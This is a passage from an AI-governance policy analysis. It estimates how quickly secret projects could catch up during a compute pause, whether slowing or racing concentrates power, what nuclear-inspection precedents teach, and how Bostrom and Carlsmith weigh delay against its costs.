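The estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), and covers 2012 to 2023. Suppose a leading developer pauses and a secret project has a share s of the compute that the leader used. If H is the halving time in months, then:

months to catch up = H × log₂(1/s)

A project with 10 per cent of the leader's compute has to wait for the compute requirement to fall to a tenth, which takes 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months. A project with 1 per cent needs 6.6 halvings, or about 53 months. China would be roughly in the 10 per cent case if it left an agreement that everyone else kept, since about a tenth of global AI compute has gone to China since 2022 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A hidden project would probably be closer to 1 per cent.

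Algorithmic progress may now be faster than its historical rate. Ho and colleagues' figure amounts to a 2.8-fold gain each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the gain at about 3.5-fold, counting later stages of training as well as the first. In 2025, Amodei guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Two other estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year in models from 2023 to 2025. It forecasts about 20-fold over the following year, with a plausible range of twofold to 200-fold.

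| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Halving time | Catch-up with 10 per cent of the leader's compute | Catch-up with 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (2012–2023) | 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 22 months | 44 months |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 20-fold | 2.8 months | 9 months | 18 months |

These times are how long a project would need to match the paused leader. If dangerous AI would take ten times the compute of the leader's last model, a project with 1 per cent of the leader's compute would have to wait for a thousandfold improvement. That would take 80 months at the historical rate and 36 months at tenfold a year. Governments can therefore gain time by setting a limit well below the level they fear, but they would also give up more of AI's benefits.

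### Why the estimates differ

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so researchers have little data. Ho found published estimates of the growth rate ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. He also reports a criticism that his earlier method could have overstated the rate by as much as ninefold.

He also thinks much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. One source of such data is distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the compute. A secret project could use distillation to catch up with the leader, but distillation alone would not put it ahead. The fastest rates in the table are therefore a better guide to how soon a project could match the leader than to how soon it could overtake.

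Another part of the gain may depend on having more chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, they could explain less than a hundredfold. Much of the rest came from a few innovations that help more as training runs grow. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

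If this pattern holds, a freeze on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and a small secret project would gain less from new methods than a large company. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from them to runs 100,000 times larger.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thought that algorithmic progress might be much slower if compute stopped growing. Two weeks later, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he concluded that the effect was probably small, because AI companies seem to measure their gains over short periods in which compute grows only a few-fold. In his invented example, holding compute fixed reduces a year's gain from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, which would extend the 10 per cent project's wait from 23 months to 30.

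### If research slows down or speeds up

A pause might itself slow research, because fewer people would work on AI and they would have less compute for experiments. If research ran at half its historical speed, the waits of 27 and 53 months would become 53 and 106 months.

AI is speeding up its own development, which could shorten the time hardware limits work on their own. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent doubling in speed to AI, and would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If algorithms improved at twice the historical speed, the waits would fall to 13 and 27 months. Chip limits do least to stop gains from using compute more efficiently, and a METR staff member quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*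 (2026) thinks these gains account for a very large part of the acceleration.

A small secret project would probably get less help from AI than Anthropic does, because it would need its few chips both to run AI researchers and to test their ideas. But AI could improve quickly. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027.

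If governments limit hardware but not research, they could reasonably hope for one to two years before a project with 10 per cent of the leader's compute catches up, and two to four years before one with 1 per cent does. Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful, and thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing catastrophic AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer.

### Lower limits and smaller clusters

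If regulators lowered the limit as algorithms improved, inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips. A group of 100,000 H100 chips would reach Aguirre's proposed cap in about four months. Starting from that cap, the table shows how many chips could later train an equally capable model in the same time.

| Time since the limit began | Chips needed at the historical rate | Chips needed at tenfold a year |
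|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 years | 12,500 | 1,000 |
| 5 years | About 550 | 1 |

A group of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could train the model after about eight years of algorithmic progress at the historical rate, or a little under four at the faster rate. Inspectors would then be looking for equipment that fits in a single rack. Nobody knows whether algorithms can keep improving for that long, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small clusters would gain less.

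Limits on running AI would also weaken. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years, though cheaper chips explain part of that.

### When both rivals keep adding chips

The catch-up calculation assumes that the secret project's compute stays the same. In Gan's model of a pause between two rival countries, the project's compute doubles every six months, but its research capacity doubles only once a year because extra chips bring diminishing returns.

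The follower initially makes 81 per cent of its progress by picking up the leader's methods. It has fewer left to pick up as it closes the gap, so at the start of the pause, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. A year into the pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though neither country had improved its AI in the meantime.

Gan then asks whether monitoring could keep the agreement going. Each country gives joint restraint a score of 2.5, a race 1.0 and successful cheating 3.2. The agreement has to meet two conditions:

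1. Monitoring must be good enough to make cheating no better than complying. In this example, a 32 per cent chance of detecting a cheat in time is enough, but monitoring has to be more intensive when there is less time.
2. Monitoring must cost each country no more than the 1.5 points it gains by avoiding a race.

Both conditions hold only while a cheat would need at least 6.9 months to catch up. That stops being true after 18.9 months.

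| Version of the model | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| The leader needs two months to restart after detecting a cheat | 10.9 months |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cooperation cannot start |

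Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, which gives both countries more reason to continue. The 31.8-month figure is the longest result the model can produce, because the planned pause lasts 36 months and a country that cheated later would not have time to catch up before it ended.

The model uses invented scores and costs, and it assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. Yet in the main example, a leader that restarted on schedule would still reach the most advanced AI first. If only who got there first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

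The finding that the time to respond shrinks is more reliable than the dates. Having less time to respond is a serious problem for Plan A, which lets compute grow and includes a five-year pause from 2035.

### Phones and home computers

People who worry about general surveillance often fear that chip limits will eventually extend to ordinary devices. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would currently take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. These devices have little memory and slow connections to each other, so they are much less useful together than their raw computing power suggests. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run spread across many locations reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, even though it used specialised AI chips.

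Algorithms would have to become a thousand times more efficient for a training run of that size to match today's frontier models. That would take about 80 months at the historical rate, or 36 months if efficiency grew tenfold a year. Better ways of linking distant chips would shorten both times.

If production of consumer devices seemed likely to double, Plan A would limit it through permits or taxes, or have manufacturers redesign the chips. Buyers would not need a licence, and production of redesigned devices would not be limited. These measures do well on the first two tests of invasiveness, because officials would deal with manufacturers and learn nothing about what people did on their phones.

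But growing production matters less than improving algorithms. Better algorithms have historically halved the compute required for training about every eight months, and each halving expands what existing devices could train as much as doubling their number would. A tax that prevented such a doubling would therefore gain little time if algorithms kept improving. Redesigned chips would be more effective, but people would keep using their old devices for years, so manufacturers would have to start well before the danger arrived. The redesign could also stop students from training small, harmless models, unless engineers found a way to block only large groups of linked devices.

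### The jump when limits end

Limits that ended suddenly could release years of progress at once. Suppose governments banned large training runs for two years but let chip production continue. The world's compute, growing 2.6-fold a year, would increase almost sevenfold. If algorithms improved at the historical rate, each chip could also do the work of eight. When the ban ended, developers could have about 54 times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) as when it began. Without a ban, they might have reached the same point gradually, with a chance to find problems in each intermediate model.

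If governments also stopped chip production, the increase would be only eightfold, and if research ran at half speed too, it would be less than threefold. Lowering the training limit as algorithms improved would hold capability steady during the ban, but all the algorithmic gains would then take effect when the ban ended. Under a fixed limit, some of those gains would appear gradually in legal models.

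Companies might also put more effort into work the limit doesn't cover. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that under a limit on pretraining, companies could use the wait to find better training methods. They could also gain a lot from reinforcement learning alone, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of overall capability and o3 scored 149, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

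OpenAI may already have been through a small version of such a jump by accident. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, show that the logarithm of its models' perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year. A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests as a possible explanation, without claiming to be certain, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research and a backlog of compute within about six months. AI's growing contribution to research could also explain the acceleration, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that it may be partly a measurement artefact.

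A jump does not necessarily cancel the benefits of a pause. In Gan's simulations, a two-year joint pause with safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent, even though both countries restart with more compute. These figures apply only if the danger ends when the first country reaches the most advanced AI. If the other country's project continues, the risk is 79 per cent with the pause and 99 per cent without it.

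Governments could make the jump smaller by lifting the limit gradually. If they let the largest permitted training run double every six months, developers would take about 17 months to use a sevenfold backlog of chips, or more than four years if factories kept adding chips at the same rate. Inspectors would have to stay throughout that period. If the agreement collapsed, governments would lose control of the timing, which is why Plan A would destroy the chips added during the deal.

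## Whether slowing AI concentrates power more than racing does

A slowdown that depends on rivals keeping a deal can end suddenly, so some people would put frontier AI under a single authority that could stop or continue without a competitor's agreement. Central control does badly on the third test of invasiveness (who can order a halt), because the body that decides whether development may continue would also own the most powerful AI. Its advocates answer that a race could leave one company or government in that position anyway.

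### The case for a central project

The main proposals differ in who would be in charge.

| Proposal | Who would run it | How it could slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| National project | The US government, as with the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb | It ends the race between American companies and can spend its lead on safety |
| Alliance project | The United States, its allies and their companies | Members set common rules and deny chips to countries without them |
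| International laboratory | Many countries, as with CERN, the European particle physics centre | Members work together on the most advanced AI, so they have less reason to race |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes the most detailed case for an alliance. Belfield expected a leading training run in 2030 to need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. If so, only a few of the richest companies and states could afford one, and the choice would be who controls a giant project. Belfield argues that a joint project could be more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state, and less threatening to other countries.

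It could also be more secure, because protecting a few shared sites against foreign spies would be easier than protecting every company. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff.

Belfield's alliance would start with a pilot project, expand it if it worked, absorb the remaining frontier projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. Absorbing the other projects would end the race among allies but also remove the competitors most able to notice if the project went wrong.

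An international laboratory might have wider support. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes a "CERN for AI" that would develop AI for civilian use worldwide and gradually become the leading developer. The less ambitious *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool their resources. It points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from such countries or work in them. Pooling resources would spread power more widely, but it would also add another competitor to the race.

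Pooling resources does not slow AI by itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and wants a coalition to share land, electricity and capital. It calculates that a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would. A coalition formed to avoid such delays would speed up AI unless its members later agreed to wait.

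Some advocates want to win the race first and control the pace of AI development afterwards. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, to offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept limits on AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. In an essay that year, Amodei imagined a coalition of democracies using AI to gain military superiority while sharing AI's benefits with countries that supported the coalition.

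A dominant alliance could impose a slowdown without waiting for its rivals to trust it. But it would have to race to become dominant, and its rivals might attack before it succeeded. Carlsmith is especially worried about plans that rely on AI-powered military dominance, even by democracies.

### Why approval between rivals leads to centralisation

Carlsmith's March 2026 essay explains how even a cooperative slowdown could drift towards central control. The difficulty comes from green-lighting, which means approving the next step once it is safe enough.

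Within one country, a regulator can approve a technology without controlling it. The US Food and Drug Administration reads a company's confidential evidence about a new medicine, but it doesn't make medicines or give the company's secrets to competitors. Many companies can stay in business, and a court can review the regulator's decision. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government, or perhaps a group of close allies, could regulate AI companies this way.

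No neutral body could do the same for the United States and China, because each government would expect any reviewer who might work for the other to leak its developers' methods.

A leak would also shorten the slowdown. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a secret project with 1 per cent of the leader's compute would need about 53 months to catch up, or 65 if its algorithms started a year behind. A leak would remove that extra year, and more could leak with each later approval.

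Governments have four broad ways to deal with this:

| Arrangement | Who sees the leading methods | Who controls the strongest AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish their methods | Everyone, including secret projects | Any developer with enough compute |
| Governments halt AI and approve nothing new | Nobody new | The developers that already lead |
| Rivals merge their work | Staff from every member | The joint project |
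| One country or alliance approves its own work and restrains others | Its own officials | That country or alliance |

The leading country's security officials would probably resist publication. A halt without approvals avoids the leak, but Carlsmith doubts it could last for decades, and it provides no way to resume development safely. Governments that reject both are left with a joint project or domination by one side, either of which would concentrate power.

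This is a strong argument, but governments may have slightly more options than it suggests. Carlsmith thinks that AI-assisted checks or a more neutral reviewer might help, and that sharing safety research is easier than sharing everything. Isolated auditors who reported little more than a yes or no would also reveal much less than publication would, but each government would still have to trust them.

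### How a race could concentrate power

Racing can also concentrate power. The AI Futures Project warns that even if a company manages to align its AI, one person or a tiny group could control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Some of the options those systems would give them would amount to taking over the world.

A race could also concentrate power without a takeover. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares the winner to Google in search or Microsoft in operating systems, except that it would receive the money that now goes to workers across the whole economy. Its government would probably intervene, and might gradually merge with the company or seize it, or the company might overthrow the government. An unregulated race could therefore end in the national project that critics of slowing fear.

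Secrecy makes AI easier to abuse. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo imagines a president secretly ordering a company to make its AI loyal to him in a constitutional crisis. A company could also give its chatbot a political bias too subtle for users to notice. Whoever led in AI and expected others to catch up would have a reason to use that lead against them before they did.

The faster AI progresses, the more power a given lead provides. Suppose the best AI's ability, on some useful measure, doubles every year. A developer six months ahead then has an AI about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival's. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes its AI 64 times as capable. These numbers are only illustrative, but this effect is why fast recursive self-improvement could turn an ordinary commercial lead into an overwhelming one.

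So far, competition has kept the leading American companies close together. If progress stays gradual, a race could spread power more widely than a central project would. The case that racing concentrates power is much stronger if AI research speeds up sharply, and Anthropic's recent doubling in speed makes that possibility harder to dismiss. Carlsmith thinks it is unclear whether some kinds of restraint would make concentrated power more or less likely overall.

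### How Plan A tries to spread power

Plan A is meant to slow AI without concentrating it in a single project. Developers would publish their algorithms and stay below a common capability ceiling, so followers could catch up while the leader waited, whereas in a fast race the lead keeps growing.

In the scenario's introduction, dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, but the forecast for 2035 is about ten companies in three to six countries. Power would still be far more dispersed than if a single laboratory held it, though ten chief executives and a few presidents could cooperate against everyone else.

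Publication is supposed to guard against this. Kokotajlo compares it to the ingredients list on packaged food. If a company says its AI is honest, outsiders could examine the training process to judge whether it rewards honesty. They could also look for instructions to favour a company or president. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, covers who may see algorithmic secrets, who gets live access to data centres and how soon others learn about experiments.

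Plan A would spread economic power too. Governments would limit the growth of computing power and robots to one doubling a year, sell permits for that growth and pay the proceeds to citizens. Voters would have AI advisers to help them notice when they were losing influence, and governments could ban AI designed to be extremely persuasive. Kokotajlo said, when asked, that publication would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator.

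Control over how capable AI could become would remain highly concentrated. The United States and China would set the limit, and according to *Introducing Plan A*, other countries would be something like observers without a real vote.

The greatest doubt is whether those two governments would adopt the parts of the plan that limit their own power. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario argues that any plan of this kind has an otherwise identical version in which the people carrying it out keep the power, such as Plan A without its privacy protections. The commenter thinks those people would always have reason to choose that version, and that only a complete shutdown avoids the problem.

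One of Plan A's authors agrees that advanced AI tends to concentrate power but replies that several governments, some of them democratic, would be much less dangerous than one dictator. This is a fair reply, though it depends on those democracies having real influence. The author also accepts that a shutdown might do better.

Companies also have good reasons to resist publication. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a member of METR's staff, calls the idea "a very tall order" because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead. The author considers outside auditing more likely but says it can be limited. When METR prepared a report on the risk of losing control of AI, it had to show why each question was relevant, and companies could remove information from the published answers. The author's friend compared this to checking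 a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints.

METR also placed an employee inside a company to test its defences, and for three weeks the employee could not share their findings even with their own manager. Auditors who work like this can catch some abuses, but the public must trust a few people whom companies or governments might pressure. If publication fails and governments keep the ceiling and the ban on open-weight models, Plan A could concentrate power much more than intended.

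### Losing ground to authoritarian states

A slowdown could also shift power from democracies to authoritarian states. Carlsmith describes three ways this might happen. Democracies might regulate their own companies while other countries carried on, an international pause might give followers time to catch up, or the approval process might reveal the leader's methods to followers. At worst, an authoritarian state could gain permanent military and economic dominance.

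Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have sometimes dismissed the danger of concentrated power too quickly. Some believe that nobody will be able to control superintelligence, so it hardly matters who builds it first. Others think that permanent dictatorship would be much less bad than extinction. Carlsmith doubts that either belief is certain enough to justify ignoring the problem.

One reply is that China would slow down too. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese developers largely build on American progress, so American restraint would leave them less to copy. This is plausible while China is behind, but the effect would weaken as China catches up and has to make its own discoveries. American rules that slowed only the release of models, not the research behind them, would do more to preserve the lead.

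Another reply is to freeze every country in its current position. That would protect the American lead, but Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get China to agree to mutual limits. The threat might get China to negotiate, but Salib's argument implies that the deal would also have to let China narrow the gap.

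The United States may therefore have to give up some of its lead to get an agreement. That could be worthwhile if both governments think a race would probably end with neither in control. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. Their interest makes an agreement more conceivable but does not show that either leader would accept a smaller advantage.

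Racing to stay ahead of an authoritarian state can also weaken democracy at home. A US project that kept its work secret, answered only to the president and aimed for military supremacy would have many of the powers that its supporters feared China would gain. Elections would protect citizens only if the people who controlled the AI had to obey the results.

### Safeguards and the record of nuclear inspection

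Carlsmith suggests limiting abuse by dividing oversight between independent bodies, setting expiry dates and requiring transparency. The arrangement could also require legislative approval. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shows how some of these safeguards work when powerful states are involved.

In 1946, the United States made its first proposal for controlling nuclear technology, an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. This was much closer to a central AI project than the IAEA is. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. The IAEA only promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries are not diverting material to weapons, and it has no bombs or army of its own.

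Divided oversight has worked fairly well at keeping the International Atomic Energy Agency from abusing its power. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 countries, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, and only the Council can impose binding sanctions. The agency has also contradicted the United States, its most powerful member. In March 2003, about two weeks before the United States invaded Iraq, the agency's head told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

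The International Atomic Energy Agency could not restrain a great power, and its rules do not treat countries equally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, and the same five can veto action by the Security Council. The United States can also keep inspectors away from activities it considers important to national security. Even if an AI agency never became tyrannical, it could help the United States and China preserve their power over everyone else.

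**Expiry dates** have a mixed record. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was first set to last 25 years, but its members made it permanent in 1995, along with the special position of the five nuclear states. The limits in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran were set to expire at different times. Critics attacked the deal for this, and the United States left it in 2018. For AI, governments could set short terms for powers to halt companies or read confidential material, and longer terms for basic inspections. If everything expired at once, an expiry date meant to guard against tyranny could also restart the race.

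**Legislative consent** makes an agreement more legitimate but does not guarantee that it will last. The US Senate approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Barack Obama did not submit the Iran deal to the Senate as a treaty, and Donald Trump abandoned it alone. But George W. Bush also withdrew from a missile defence treaty that the Senate had approved. Ordinary laws limiting what the president could do with AI would provide stronger protection, since only Congress could repeal them. A vote by China's legislature would add little, because it has never rejected a proposal from the country's leaders.

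**Transparency** is limited at the IAEA, which publishes its general conclusions but keeps most inspection details confidential. Countries might otherwise refuse to let inspectors in. An AI agency could keep companies' methods secret and still publish its rules, its votes, every order to halt work and the number of times officials read confidential material. Citizens could use this information to monitor the agency, though they would not see everything its officials saw.

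Inspectors have also missed serious cheating. Before 1991, a secret weapons programme ran in Iraq while the agency regularly inspected the country's declared nuclear sites. Governments responded by giving inspectors wider access, which made inspections more effective and more intrusive.

Nuclear oversight is a better precedent for stopping AI development than for approving it. IAEA inspectors check whether uranium or plutonium is missing. They never have to decide whether a rival's next bomb is safe enough to build, so the agency has largely avoided the problem Carlsmith describes.

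Belfield's proposed International AI Agency might avoid part of it too. The agency would check whether each country had an adequate system for regulating frontier AI, and countries without one could not import advanced chips. National regulators could read their own companies' secrets, while the agency examined how well the regulators did their job. This would work best among allies. China makes some of its own chips, and the United States would still have to decide whether it trusted a Chinese regulator's approval.

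## How to weigh delay against its costs

Even during a well-supervised slowdown, people would die of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured, and civilisation would remain exposed to pandemics and nuclear war. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends mainly on how quickly it reduces the danger from AI. Choosing between ways to slow AI also requires estimating the harm each could do.

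### Bostrom's case for a short wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but the disease will do so eventually, and a better surgeon may become available if the patient waits. He uses this analogy for the decision to build superintelligence and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

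His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

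(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent. The calculation leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, so neither figure is a recommended level of risk. It also treats 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as 40, although few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

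Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. The risk from AI starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r as safety research advances. People face a yearly death rate of m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The wait that maximises life expectancy is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 per cent a year (1/40) and m₁ at about 0.07 per cent. The table shows some results.

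| Yearly fall in AI risk, as a share of what remains | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes the most sense when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough because researchers soon finish most of the work. If it is very slow, a short wait is often better too, because people would die during a longer delay that added little safety.

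The formula also implies that if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19 per cent, whether it started at 50 or 80 per cent. Many people would find that level shocking. It is so high because the formula counts a death from AI the same as a death from old age, and gives no weight to the future generations who would never be born.

Bostrom tests several other assumptions. If people discount future benefits by 3 per cent a year, the 8-month wait in the table becomes 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, that wait disappears. People who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the wait.

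The timing of a pause also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help them. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress and then diminishing returns. In most of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts from a few months to a few years. He also finds that setting a fixed launch date is worse than testing the system repeatedly, launching soon if it keeps passing and waiting longer if it fails.

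These results depend on counting only people who are already alive. In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not necessarily endorse this view all things considered, but thought it could be part of a more plausible one. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent. At 58, he is more worried about AI killing him before he reaches 65 than about missing its benefits.

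### Carlsmith's break-even rates

Carlsmith accepts the basic trade-off but thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives almost the same rate.

The two rates differ because people become more likely to die as they age. A constant rate of 2.5 per cent would give people an average of 40 more years of life, but the true rate for today's population starts much lower and rises later. Carlsmith's figure is therefore better for a delay of a few years. Using it in Bostrom's formula would extend the 9.4-year wait to about 20 years, although that is somewhat too long because the death rate would rise during the wait.

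Carlsmith also wants to give future generations a lot of weight. For them, the main cost of delay is the chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation first. He puts this chance at 0.1 per cent a year, or roughly 10 per cent a century, rounding up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6 per cent.

Delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, depending on whose survival counts. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent today and would be 19 per cent after a year's wait. Launching now gives an 80 per cent chance of survival. Waiting gives the average person 0.9925 × 81, or about 80.4 per cent, and gives civilisation 0.999 × 81, or about 80.9 per cent, so both gain. If the wait reduced the risk by only half a point, civilisation would still gain, but the average person would be slightly worse off.

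Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve these reductions for at least a few years, though maybe not for decades. This is plausible if the starting risk is high. Cutting a 50 per cent risk by a tenth in the first year removes 5 percentage points, far more than either background risk. But the case for delay depends most on how quickly safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, and nobody has measured that.

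The argument for delay is much weaker if AI is already fairly safe. If other dangers carry a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year delay adds about 1 percentage point of risk, so it could not reduce the total risk if the risk from AI were only 1 per cent. Carlsmith therefore disagrees with people who would pause for even a very small risk, or would wait for something like a mathematical proof of safety. The delay would add more risk if weaker AI made biological attacks easier in the meantime, and less if safe superintelligence left some of the other dangers in place.

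Binder (2021) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about humanity as a whole in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. With Carlsmith's 0.1 per cent background risk and AI risk falling by 3 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula implies that delay should end once AI risk reaches about 3 per cent. Binder also warns that selfish actors would accept larger gambles than humanity should, so giving them better safety techniques might not always make the world safer.

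### Adding the risk of tyranny

These calculations treat delay as if someone could simply choose a date. A real slowdown needs a method, and the method could do lasting harm. Bostrom warns that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world in a more totalitarian direction, and concentrated power is Carlsmith's main worry about slowing AI. The calculation can include that danger:

net benefit = AI risk removed − background risk during the delay − (added chance of lasting tyranny × how bad tyranny is compared with extinction)

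All the inputs in this example are invented except Carlsmith's background risk of 0.1 points a year. Chip tracking delays AI progress by three years, roughly as long as hardware limits might work on their own. Adding research policing extends the delay to ten years.

| | Chip tracking | Chip tracking and research policing |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk removed | 6 points | 10 points |
| Length of delay | 3 years | 10 years |
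| Background risk | 0.3 points | 1.0 point |
| Net benefit before the cost of tyranny | 5.7 points | 9.0 points |

Research policing, the harsher method, is ahead by 3.3 percentage points before counting the added risk of lasting tyranny. If such tyranny is as bad as extinction, governments should choose policing only if it raises the chance of tyranny by less than 3.3 points. The limit falls to 1.1 points if tyranny is three times as bad as extinction, and rises to 6.6 if it is half as bad because people might eventually recover their freedom.

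Changing one input at a time shows how fragile the result is.

| Change to the example | Chip tracking | With research policing | Extra tyranny cost at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 9.0 | 3.3 |
| Research policing brings the total removed to 8 points, not 10 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Background risk is 0.4 points a year | 4.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Only people now alive count, with a death rate of 0.75% | 3.8 | 2.5 | Chip tracking is already better |
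| Both methods remove a tenth as much AI risk | 0.3 | 0.0 | Chip tracking is already better |

If the aim is to protect civilisation over the long term, the most important estimates are those of AI risk removed and of the risk of tyranny. Background risk matters little unless it is several times higher than Carlsmith thinks. But for people alive now, the length of the delay can decide whether it is worthwhile. Research policing adds seven years to the delay and removes another 4 percentage points of AI risk, or about 0.57 points a year. That is well above civilisation's background risk but below the 0.75 per cent of people who die each year. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 per cent, neither method would be worthwhile for people now alive.

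The first few years of delay will probably remove more risk per year than later ones, because researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. The case for a harsher method depends on what it adds in the later years, so someone can support chip tracking and oppose research policing without thinking that AI is safe or that tyranny is likely.

A fair estimate would also compare the chance of tyranny with and without the method, since an AI race can concentrate power too. If chip tracking made tyranny less likely overall, that reduction would add to its net benefit. The overall effect is uncertain, so a cautious estimate should allow for either a higher or a lower chance of tyranny.

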